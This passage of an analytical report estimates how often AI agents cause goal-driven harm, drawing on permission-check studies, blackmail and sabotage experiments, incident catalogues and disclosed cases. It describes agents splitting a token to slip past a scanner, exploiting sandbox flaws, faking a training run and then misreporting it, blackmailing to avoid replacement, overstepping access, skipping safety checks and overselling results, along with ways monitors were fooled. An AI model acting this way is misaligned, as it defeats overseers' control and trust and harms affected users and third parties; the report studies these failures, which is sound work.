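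An earlier Anthropic test, more closely related to goal-driven harm, used 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent understood the user's goal but went beyond what the user would have approved in order to reach it. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. In the case of the customer notes, this would be like treating a developer's instruction to "do whatever it takes to get this running" as consent. Anthropic called auto mode an improvement for people who had been skipping permissions altogether, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

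Two independent studies found much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code in April on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up files without a clear statement of which ones. Of the actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the check because they were edits inside the project folder. In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reran the tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The study then added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change and whose they were, and had the checks judge the same actions again.

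| Test | Unwanted actions | Check | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | Clearly dangerous commands | Claude Code | 89% |
| Anthropic, internal cases | Real overeager actions | Claude Code | 83% |
| Ji and colleagues | Out of scope, limits unstated | Claude Code | 19% |
| Yang and colleagues | Out of scope, limits unstated | Claude Code | 46% |
| Yang and colleagues | Out of scope, limits unstated | Codex | 7% |
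| Yang and colleagues | Out of scope, limits unstated | Qwen Code | 20% |
| Yang and colleagues | Same actions, limits stated | Claude Code | 92% |
| Yang and colleagues | Same actions, limits stated | Codex | 74–80% |
| Yang and colleagues | Same actions, limits stated | Qwen Code | 80% |

The low figures come mainly from missing information. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read stated the rule that made the action wrong. A careful reviewer without background knowledge would also have missed many of them. Ji and colleagues likewise say that their result reflects a different workload from Anthropic's and does not contradict Anthropic's result. Most of these actions were also closer to blunders than to goal-driven harm, because the agent could not have known they were out of scope. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the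 limits stated, the three agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. On these tasks, clear instructions reduced the number of attempts that checks had to catch.

But ordinary requests are often as vague as the ones in the benchmark, and developers rarely state whose files an agent may delete. The study also found errors that clearer instructions would not fix. When the limits were stated, Codex's reviewer correctly rated most of the out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, mostly because it considered the damage small or reversible. Once the limits were clear, giving a check the results of the agent's earlier commands cut misses from 9% to 2% across a range of models. Anthropic withholds these results to protect its check from attackers, which makes the check more likely to miss the agent's own errors.

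Stronger models did not reliably help either. Replacing the model behind Claude Code's check reduced its misses from ten to one, but only because the new model refused to answer at the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. With the new model, the check also blocked far more legitimate work. When Yang and colleagues ran the unchanged check on the same 24 actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A read-only database account, by contrast, blocks writes every time. Resilient Cyber reports that Willison had earlier objected to AI-based protections because they are "non-deterministic by nature".

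False alarms also make it hard to tell how many dangerous actions the checks stop. At the payroll company Gusto, auto mode had blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May, which Anthropic presented as evidence that the check was working. But if the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 of them has about a 10% chance of at least one false block, so Gusto's figure could arise without any dangerous attempts. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, a check with the same false-block rate that missed 17% of dangerous actions would make about 400 false blocks and eight correct ones in 100,000 actions.

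### What approval can have prevented

In the four-factor model, the number of harms is proportional to 1 − s, the share of attempts that oversight fails to stop. If people stop 13.6% of dangerous actions, removing their approval would raise the number of harms by only about 16%. At the 5% rate for long sessions, the increase would be about 5%. Even with the attentive participants in Yan's experiment, removing approval would multiply the number of harms by about two and a half, far less than the hundredfold effect in the pure prevention case. It would have made no difference in the quarter of Claude Code sessions that began in bypass mode in June, because they had no prompts to remove.

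Click-through approval therefore cannot have prevented much of the harm that agents might have done before mid-2026. Users may have prevented more by rejecting a plan or supplying a missing file before the agent went looking for it.

Automated checks could have a much larger effect. If they stop 83% to 89% of harmful attempts, removing them would multiply the harms by six to nine. The effect could be far smaller when users don't state limits. Auto mode was opt-in until August 14, 2026, so it cannot explain much of the low number of harms before then, except among people who had chosen it.

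Sandboxes and restricted accounts are therefore the technical controls most likely to have prevented harm in the earlier period. It is hard to measure how much they prevented, because a developer who gives an agent a read-only account may never find out whether it would have deleted anything. If they prevented little, then early harms were rare mostly because agents seldom attempted serious harm, or failed when they did.

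## Harmful attempts seen in tests and stopped in use

Both main explanations assume that agents attempt harmful actions to achieve a goal, while the no-tendency explanation is that they don't. Evidence on such attempts comes from experiments designed to provoke them and from records of what agents did in ordinary tests and in actual use.

### The blackmail experiment of 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study in which 16 models acted as agents with access to the email of invented companies. In the best-known scenario, the agent learned that it was about to be replaced and that the person responsible was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed that person in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, the agent could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to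 die.

Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived. Anthropic itself called the emergency scenario "extremely contrived". In a passage that Willison quotes, it said the harmful behaviour arose when the agent had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve its goal. *I must delete the evidence*, a 2026 paper on agents that cover up crimes, repeats the study's description of the emergency as "highly improbable".

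The objection limits what the percentages mean, because the study measured how often an agent chose harm once it was cornered. The attempt rate in the four-factor model also depends on how often agents are cornered. If agents were cornered in one run in ten million, a 96% blackmail rate would produce about one attempt per ten million runs. The study showed that the models were capable of choosing blackmail, but it didn't show that they were likely to do it in an office.

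Anthropic later investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which attributes the behaviour mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. The researchers think that the model, when placed in an unfamiliar role, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters often do in fiction. Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had another name. This partly supports the critics, but an agent with a working email account can still hurt somebody by acting out a story.

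### Why newer models' low scores prove less than they seem to

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later in 2025, almost never blackmailed anyone in the same test. Anthropic had trained it on invented dilemmas much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. In their experiments, training on such dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits. A developer that relied on the test would therefore have lost a warning sign even though most of the misbehaviour remained.

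The developer got better results by training a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant in these conversations takes no action itself, but the training reduced harmful choices in the staged tests as much as a far larger set of dilemmas imitating those tests did. The model also did better on a broader assessment. A low rate of harmful choices is more informative after this kind of training, because the developer did not teach the model the answers to the tests.

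Models may also behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signals that it was being evaluated, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail and corporate-espionage scenarios and found clear refusals of espionage from every model. Some blackmail runs ended while the model was still deliberating, apparently on the way to a refusal. The paper concludes that a real test now needs harder, less widely known scenarios.

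### How 2026 models behave in new scenarios

Lynch and colleagues wrote such scenarios and ran each one 20 times per model. In one, an agent works on a research project at an AI company. The project lead has overruled the agent's objections and decided to train out a model's ability to report on its own states. Acting as the agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro planted a file of zeros where the training program would load it, so that the run appeared to succeed but changed nothing. It then reported a routine success and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions.

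Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered covertly in 11 of its 20 runs and openly in another eight. The other eleven models interfered covertly in only one of 220 runs, when Kimi K2.6 made an unauthorised backup without telling anyone. Open interference was much more common. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team.

In another scenario, the agent finds that its company has published a misleading safety result, and leadership tells it to drop the matter. Across 13 models, agents sent confidential information outside the company in nine of 260 runs. In a third scenario, a founder asks an agent to hide a suspicious payment from investors. Some models altered the records in nearly every run, but this is misuse because they were obeying a dishonest user. In a few runs, GPT-5.5 instead warned the investors from the founder's laptop after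 being told to stop, which was an out-of-scope action with a good motive.

These results show that some 2026 models will override an operator when they have a strong moral objection and a way to act on it, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models, so a low score may only mean that they didn't find a scenario in which that model fails. By the rule of three, even a model with no failures in 20 runs could have a failure rate of up to about 15%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model's. The model interfered covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so suspicion of a test doesn't clearly explain the sabotage.

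### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. It leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR found 18 of the cases in its own tests of what models can do and 24 in public documents, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. METR believes that most of the public cases happened during real use.

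The catalogue grades overreach and deception (steps to avoid detection or hide what the agent did) in four tiers each, defined by the oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers behaviour within the task's limits, and higher tiers cover getting past routine security or monitoring. The top tier covers resisting people who are actively investigating the agent or trying to shut it down. Within each tier, a Claude model scores overreach by how hard the same act would be for a person, and deception by how hard it would be to discover reliably.

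In the sales report example, breaking into the server would count as overreach, and telling the manager that a colleague had supplied the figures would add deception. Twenty-five cases in the catalogue combine the two, including five in which the agent's steps could have fooled a user who looked more closely. In none of the 44 cases did the agent effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them where somebody applied it.

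That conclusion is encouraging about the known cases, but it is partly a result of how they were collected. An agent that had erased its traces would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR says that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. Even a careful search can miss cases. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins during tests and later found another in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed.

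Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. This split reflects which companies publish such cases more than whose agents misbehave.

METR used these incidents in its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026 and drew on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether agents could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible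 within months.

This judgement rested partly on monitors' ability to read agents' reasoning. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving agent, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. In early 2026, a monitor could usually read the equivalent of those notes, because agents wrote out their reasoning on hard tasks.

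### Whether the no-tendency explanation survives

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to finish the task or appear to finish it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 likewise reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

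These findings weaken the no-tendency explanation if pursuing an assigned task too far counts as goal-driven, but do little to weaken it if the agent must be pursuing an agenda of its own. However, "routinely" refers to hard tasks, and neither source gives a rate for everyday work.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* does give rates. The lab had a model judge about 8,600 real programming sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and its own staff's work. One behaviour it looked for was monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens the monitoring or review of its work without the user's permission. For example, an agent might merge code into a program's main version without authorisation, or reason that it should not disable a test and then quietly disable it. Transluce called a case severe if it was flagrant or had significant consequences.

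The judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 public sessions (about 95). In Transluce's own 3,671 sessions, the rate rounded to 0.0%, so there was at most one case. The two groups probably differed in their tasks, models and working habits, and people who share their sessions publicly are not a random sample of programmers. Transluce also had a second model challenge every severe verdict to avoid false accusations, which would tend to make the reported rates too low.

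Severe evasion in one session in fifty would be far too frequent to fit a strict no-tendency explanation. But skipping a code review is much less serious than breaking into another company's server. Many unauthorised merges do no damage, so attempts at serious harm must be rarer, but the study does not show by how much.

### Three actions that Anthropic's automated check stopped

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it described three actions attempted by its own staff's agents that the automated check had blocked before they did damage.

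In one case, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. This was goal-driven, because publishing was another way to deliver the report after the approved route had failed. Anthropic does not say what the report contained, so it is unclear whether publishing it would have been harmful.

In another incident, an agent in a long session tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of specialised chips in use for training. Anthropic's short description doesn't establish whether this was goal-driven. The agent may have been trying to free up computers for its own job, or it may have been cleaning up and mistakenly believed that everything it targeted belonged to it.

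The remaining agent had instructions to set up read-only access to billing information, but chose a role with full administrative control of the account. It may have picked that role because the role was sure to work, or it may have misunderstood what the role allowed. Granting the role would have done no harm by itself, but it would have removed a barrier to anything someone did with the account later.

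Only the attempted publication is clearly goal-driven on the published facts. Anthropic's engineers draw nearly the same distinction in their account of building auto mode, where they separate overeager behaviour from honest mistakes about what an action will affect. They list two other causes of dangerous actions, hijacking by an attacker and misaligned models with goals of their own, and say they did not see the second in practice.

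Their internal log contains clearer examples of overstepping. After a login error, one agent began searching configuration files for other credentials without asking permission. When another agent's software release failed a safety check, the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Both cases resemble that of the sales agent at the locked server.

### The model that OpenAI paused

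On July 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not covered.

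In one incident, an AI model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model's sandbox blocked outside access, but the model spent an hour finding a flaw in it and then submitted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking entries cited it.

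In another incident, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a piece of text that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them only when the program ran, so the scanner did not detect the whole token. The model wrote in its reasoning and in comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

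Both actions were goal-driven, and the first control failed each time. OpenAI found the problems by monitoring the model, so it could pause access before more people used the system. The pause limited further harm but did not prevent the public submission.

The comparison with earlier models matters more for the two main explanations, because some of what looked like restraint may have been a lack of ability or persistence. According to OpenAI, those models usually stopped at a sandbox restriction and returned to the user. In the contest task they were less persistent, failed to find a flaw and gave up on the submission. The four-factor model treats the attempt rate *a* and the success rate *c* as separate, but a more persistent agent can raise both. Harms could then grow faster with ability than the earlier calculations suggest.

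OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

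### Why a block is not a prevented harm

The incidents at the two companies differ in what, if anything, stopped the agent and in what would probably have happened otherwise. The last two rows come from OpenAI's replay test.

| Action | What stopped it | Likely result if it had gone ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a report on a public site | Automated check | A leak, if the report was confidential |
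| Killing processes across two thousand pods | Automated check | Lost computing time and interrupted training |
| Granting an administrator role | Automated check | No immediate damage, but a greater risk later |
| Submitting results to a public contest | Nothing; staff closed it afterwards | It went ahead, and others copied the method |
| Entering other employees' pods | The attempts failed | Unknown |
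| Killing every process it could on one pod | The command timed out | Lost work on that pod |

A count of blocks would include only the top three rows. It would omit the successful submission and the two near misses that failed without the monitor's intervention. It would also record a success in the split-token case, because the scanner blocked the first attempt, even though the agent then found a way around it.

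The opposite error is to count every block as a prevented harm. Suppose an automated check records 1,000 blocks in a month, and staff reviewing them find 600 false alarms. Another 100 are repeat tries by agents the check had already stopped, which leaves 300 separate attempts. If a third of those would have failed anyway, 200 would have succeeded. If people would have noticed and reversed three quarters of those before anyone suffered, the 1,000 blocks prevented 50 harms.

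Mistakes in programming can often be undone. A deleted branch of code often survives on somebody's computer, and a training job can usually restart from a saved copy, though the work done since is lost. But nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a leaked report. Blocking two actions that look equally reckless in a log can therefore prevent very different amounts of harm.

Even a count of 50 prevented harms means little without the number of runs. Fifty in 10,000 runs would be one in 200, which would make agents too dangerous for most work, while 50 in ten million would be one in 200,000. The number of harmful actions the check missed also matters, since if it missed another 50, it stopped only half. Anthropic does not say how many sessions its three examples came from, and METR's 44 cases have no common total. METR chose its own 18 as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions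 that it had judged to be cheating.

Models also do much of the counting, and Lynch and colleagues found that a model's labels can depend on what it is told they will be used for. They asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on moral grounds. When the prompt said that a "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the prompt attached that consequence to the opposite label, the error rate fell to 16.7%. A stricter definition of compliance cut the errors sharply, partly because the model often declined to give a label. METR's and Transluce's judges worked under different conditions, so this doesn't discredit their figures. But an AI company that uses models to count near misses for its own training should have people check a sample.

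### How successful prevention hides the danger

When a control works, the computing cluster keeps running, the report stays private, and nobody outside the company has any reason to ask what nearly happened. Outsiders know about the three blocked actions only because Anthropic used them to explain a product change. If Anthropic hadn't disclosed them, the public record would have looked the same as if its agents had never attempted them.

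This can lead a company to remove a control because it has worked. A manager who sees a year with no losses and many false alarms has an obvious reason to loosen the control. OpenAI made its new safeguards cautious at first and has since been tuning them to interrupt users less, while trying not to weaken them. A month without incidents afterwards could mean that the tuning succeeded or that the model had no occasion to misbehave.

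The calm after OpenAI restored access also has two possible explanations. OpenAI had changed the model's training and its monitoring together, so the agent may now attempt less, or the monitor may stop more. The replay test does not fully separate these explanations because, as OpenAI notes, the model does not always repeat a misbehaviour when it faces the same situation again. To measure the monitor's effect, OpenAI would have to replay each situation many times, with the monitor on in half the runs and off in the rest.

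## Harms recorded from agents in ordinary use

A company can keep quiet about the attempts it blocks, but when a harm gets past every control, the victim may complain. Public records of harm are still hard to use for estimating how often agents cause it, mainly because the people who keep the records set out to count something broader.

### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database covers harms involving any kind of AI. It groups press reports of the same event under one numbered incident, and by late September 2026 the numbers had reached at least 1697. Most of these incidents do not involve agents choosing to do harm. Incident 1697, for example, concerns a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners.

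Even the entries about agents differ in who chose the harmful act. In Incident 1263, a Chinese state-linked operator reportedly used Claude Code for espionage, which is misuse. In Incident 1613, Anthropic instructed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, during an evaluation, to get around a sandbox's network restrictions and contact a researcher. According to the AI Incident Database, the model did both and later went beyond its instructions by posting details of its method on several public websites.

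The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, builds its AI monitor from news articles. A model writes each summary and an explanation of whether the event is an incident, in which harm occurred, or only a hazard. One entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, classes the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July as an incident and attributes them to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. It records the industry and the types of harm, but not whether the models broke in as a means to a goal. Another entry, *Anthropic's Claude Source Code Leak Reveals Ambitious AI Agent Capabilities* (2026), covers an accidental leak of source code that revealed plans for always-on agents but involved no action by an agent.

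Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) is a live tracker of reported incidents in which agents escaped a sandbox, exceeded their mandate or acted without authorisation. Paolo Passeri, whose site compiles statistics on cyberattacks, started it on October 8. It sorts incidents by company, agent, technique and means of entry. An incident involving two companies counts once for each, so the company totals can add up to more than the number of incidents. The tracker does not sort incidents by motive, so an agent that exceeded its mandate by mistake appears alongside one that did so to finish a task.

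### A hand count of one registry

None of these databases counts goal-driven harms separately, but a smaller registry, Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, is short enough to sort by hand. Oso sells security controls for agents, so it has a commercial interest in making the problem look large.

The registry has 25 entries. Nine appear under "tricked agents" and five under "weaponized agents". These mostly concern attackers, or researchers showing what an attacker could do. Of the 11 under "uncontrolled agents", only six describe an agent whose own action caused or risked harm. The other five are general warnings or ordinary security faults, such as a bug that let users of Asana's software see other customers' projects.

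| Case | What the agent did | Goal-driven? | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding assistant, July 2025 | Deleted a live production database | Possibly | Perhaps backups |
| Google Antigravity | Wiped a user's D drive while trying to clear a project's cache | No, a blunder | Nothing |
| Amazon's coding tool, December 2025 | Caused a 13-hour outage while resolving a fault | Probably not | The outage hit one service in parts of mainland China |
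| Meta's internal agent | Posted advice on a company forum without approval | The posting possibly, the resulting data exposure no | The exposure lasted under two hours, with no confirmed misuse |
| OpenClaw, a personal assistant | Sent over 500 messages to its user, the user's wife and random contacts | Probably not | The user patched the code |
| An agent using the hosting service Vercel | Invented a repository ID and deployed the unknown code it pointed to | Probably not | Luck, because the code was harmless |

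Replit's assistant comes closest to the definition. According to Oso, it ignored an instruction not to change any code 11 times, made up test data and deleted the database. The user had therefore ruled out the deletion, but it was goal-driven only if the assistant chose it as a way to get something done, and Oso's entry gives no reason for it. Nobody stopped the deletion. Oso mentions backups and a new one-click restore feature among the remedies but doesn't say how much data the user recovered.

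In the Meta case, an engineer asked the agent to analyse a colleague's question. The agent posted an answer, possibly to complete the task. The serious harm came later, when another employee followed the advice and set off a chain of events that exposed sensitive company and user data to engineers who were not authorised to see it. This exposure did not serve any goal the agent was pursuing.

Amazon attributed its outage to a failure of access control, not to the tool's autonomy. The engineer had let the tool fix a fault without the required approval from a colleague, and the tool had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has a commercial reason to prefer this explanation, but it fits the facts, and the company responded by making peer review mandatory and tightening permissions.

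By this count, six of the 25 entries involve an agent acting on its own. None of the six is clearly goal-driven, though two might be. The registry lacks two well-known cases from early 2026. In one, an agent deleted a researcher's inbox. This looks like a blunder, because the agent had lost an instruction to confirm first. In the other, an agent published an attack on a volunteer who maintained open-source software. That would be goal-driven if the agent meant the attack to help it get something, such as acceptance of its code.

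In most of the six cases, the agents had the access they needed and their commands worked, so incompetence did not limit the damage. In at least three, an approval step was missing. Antigravity was running in a "Turbo" mode that executes commands without approval, Amazon's engineer skipped the peer approval, and Meta's agent posted without waiting for permission. This supports the prevention explanation only weakly, because the registry omits all the unsupervised runs in which nothing went wrong.

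### What Anthropic disclosed in October

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, contains clearer examples of goal-driven action. They come from tests and the company's own work, so they are only partly evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic sorted them into four groups: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get around limits in a browsing tool.

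The case closest to ordinary work arose in an Anthropic researcher's statistics project. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the project used a state agency's database that charged a fee. Claude Mythos 5 avoided paying by running its queries with an access token taken from the agency's public dashboard. This was goal-driven because the model got around the fee to obtain the data. The harm was an unpaid fee and unauthorised access.

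The sales report example closely resembles a case in which Claude Mythos Preview was doing a scientific analysis and could not reach a tool hosted by a university. One script on the university's server would return any file on request, so the model used it to get the script's source code. It then found a flaw in the code and exploited the flaw to run commands on the server. Mythos 5 also found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the server behind the map.

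The visa applications are harder to classify. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a test model submitted one application through the State Department's public website in May and 19 more in August. The practice environments had failed to load, according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026). These appear to be the forms that Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) says the model submitted instead of stopping first. The action was goal-driven if the model knew that the site was real and submitted the forms to complete its exercise, but it was a blunder if the model mistook the site for the practice version. The applications were incomplete, and the State Department processed none of them.

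The false murder tip probably does not count as goal-driven. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", though the page contained no description. Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, but says this view may change. Its explanation is plausible, because the model gained nothing from being believed and left the contact fields empty. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

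As far as the published accounts show, no person or technical control stopped the model during any of these actions. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of them were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. In the four-factor model, the chance of success in these cases was high and the chance of being stopped was close to zero. The damage was small mostly because the tasks were modest. An agent that needs one scientific tool has little reason to use anything else on a university's server, although the same flaw might have let it do much more.

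Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built tooling that blocked all the described cases in tests, but those tests do not show how the tooling would perform on a new kind of workaround.

### Surveys in which half of firms report a rogue agent

Company surveys are much more alarming. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports a survey by the security vendor Salt Security in which 49.8% of security and technology professionals confirmed or suspected that an AI agent had taken an unauthorised action in the past 12 months. The headline of another article, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026), gives a similar share for British companies.

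Such figures are weak evidence about goal-driven harm. Salt Security sells protection against the problem it measured, and its figure combines suspected and confirmed cases. An unauthorised action could be a mistake, the result of someone hijacking the agent, or a harmless overstep. The article treats the result as showing that nearly half of all organisations had been affected, but the respondents were individuals, and several might work for the same firm. It also reports that only 12.5% of organisations could consistently trace an agent's activity from the first instruction to the final output, so most of the others would struggle to establish why an agent had acted.

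Two other surveys in the same article are even less relevant. IBM found that 80% of executives in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had seen an AI-related incident reach their board or top management, but this figure covers every kind of AI, not just agents. Workato, which sells automation software, asked IT executives for a forecast, and almost two thirds expected an agent to cause a public security or compliance incident within 18 months.

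Even an accurate figure of one half would reveal little about how often agents misbehave. If each firm makes n independent runs and each run has a small chance r of an unauthorised action, the share of firms with at least one is about

1 − e^(−nr)

For this to equal 49.8%, nr must be about 0.69. That is one unauthorised action in about 14,500 runs if each firm has 10,000 runs, or one in about 1.45 million if each has a million. The share would also rise each year as firms used agents more, even if the agents behaved exactly as before.

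### Why recorded cases can rise or fall without any change in behaviour

Press attention raises the count of recorded incidents. The AI Incident Database lists 34 reports for the espionage case and three for the Claude Mythos Preview evaluation. Similar events at a little-known company might attract none. After the Hugging Face attack in July, journalists had more reason to look for such stories, and companies to search their logs.

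New reporting practices would also increase the number of public cases, even if agents caused no more harm. After Anthropic's October disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force created that month, told all AI companies that notifying those affected and fixing the damage was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not specify penalties. Anthropic also says it is trying to publish standalone reports on model behaviour more often.

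Late disclosure can make events seem more recent than they are. The public learned in October about visa applications from May and August and a police tip from July. A chart by date of publication would show an autumn surge in events that happened in spring and summer.

Some events go unnoticed, so the recorded count is lower than the true one. On September 28, Anthropic discovered the false police tip, which the model had submitted 72 days earlier. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier scan of test transcripts also found break-ins that two of the three affected companies had not noticed.

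Small deceptions in everyday programming are even less likely to reach a database, because a user who believes the agent has nothing to report. Besides monitor evasion, Transluce looked for sessions in which an agent oversold its success, and found severe cases in about 86 (1.8%) of 4,788 public sessions. In one example of overselling, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said the tests were converted.

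Private logs hold many more episodes than the public record. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands, of which most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, stresses that phrase to ask about the rest. Few of these episodes may count as harms, but even 1% would be hundreds.

Some events can't be classified because too little is known about them. Cross describes a fleet of agents that generated their own authentication tokens and varied their requests to evade a mapping service's anti-bot systems, apparently without human instruction. Nobody has identified who ran the agents or what they had been told to do, so the case could be either misuse or a goal-driven harm.

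### What the record implies about trend and severity

A simple formula separates the possible causes of a rising count:

recorded harms = N × h × d

Here N is the number of runs, h is the true number of harms per run, and d is the share of harms that become public. Suppose recorded harms rise fivefold in a year in which use grows tenfold and the share made public doubles. Then h has fallen to a quarter of its earlier value. If use only doubles and the share made public stays the same, h is two and a half times its earlier value. Agent use clearly grew fast in 2026, but nobody has published industry-wide figures for N or d that would show which case is closer to the truth.

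The record of misuse has the same problem, although it is better organised. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 289 reported cyberattacks since January 2023 in which attackers used AI or credibly may have. It dates 80 of them to 2025 and 177 to 2026 up to November 17, a rate of about 200 a year. If use of AI agents in 2026 was more than two and a half times its 2025 level, reported attacks per unit of use fell. According to the site, its figures reflect what people noticed and wrote up. Of the 289 cases, 201 had only one independent publisher.

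In its data, AI carried out part of the attack itself in 13 of the 80 cases from 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 (45%). Human attackers set the aims, so these are not goal-driven harms. But they suggest that by 2026 agents outside the laboratory could perform many of the steps a harmful agent would need, so lack of ability is a less convincing explanation for the shortage of goal-driven cases.

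The record supports firmer conclusions about severity. The worst outcomes among the ordinary-use cases above were lost files, a deleted database, a 13-hour outage and a brief exposure of sensitive data. Small harms often go unreported, but a disaster is hard to miss, so d is probably much closer to one for the most serious events. The absence of a publicly known disaster is therefore better evidence that disasters are rare than a short list of minor harms is that minor harms are rare. This evidence is weakest for data theft, which can do serious damage while going unnoticed for months.

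## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

The best-documented case of goal-driven harm occurred during a test rather than in ordinary use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on August 26, describe the incident in detail. For METR's report, two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

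### A hacking test with impossible tasks

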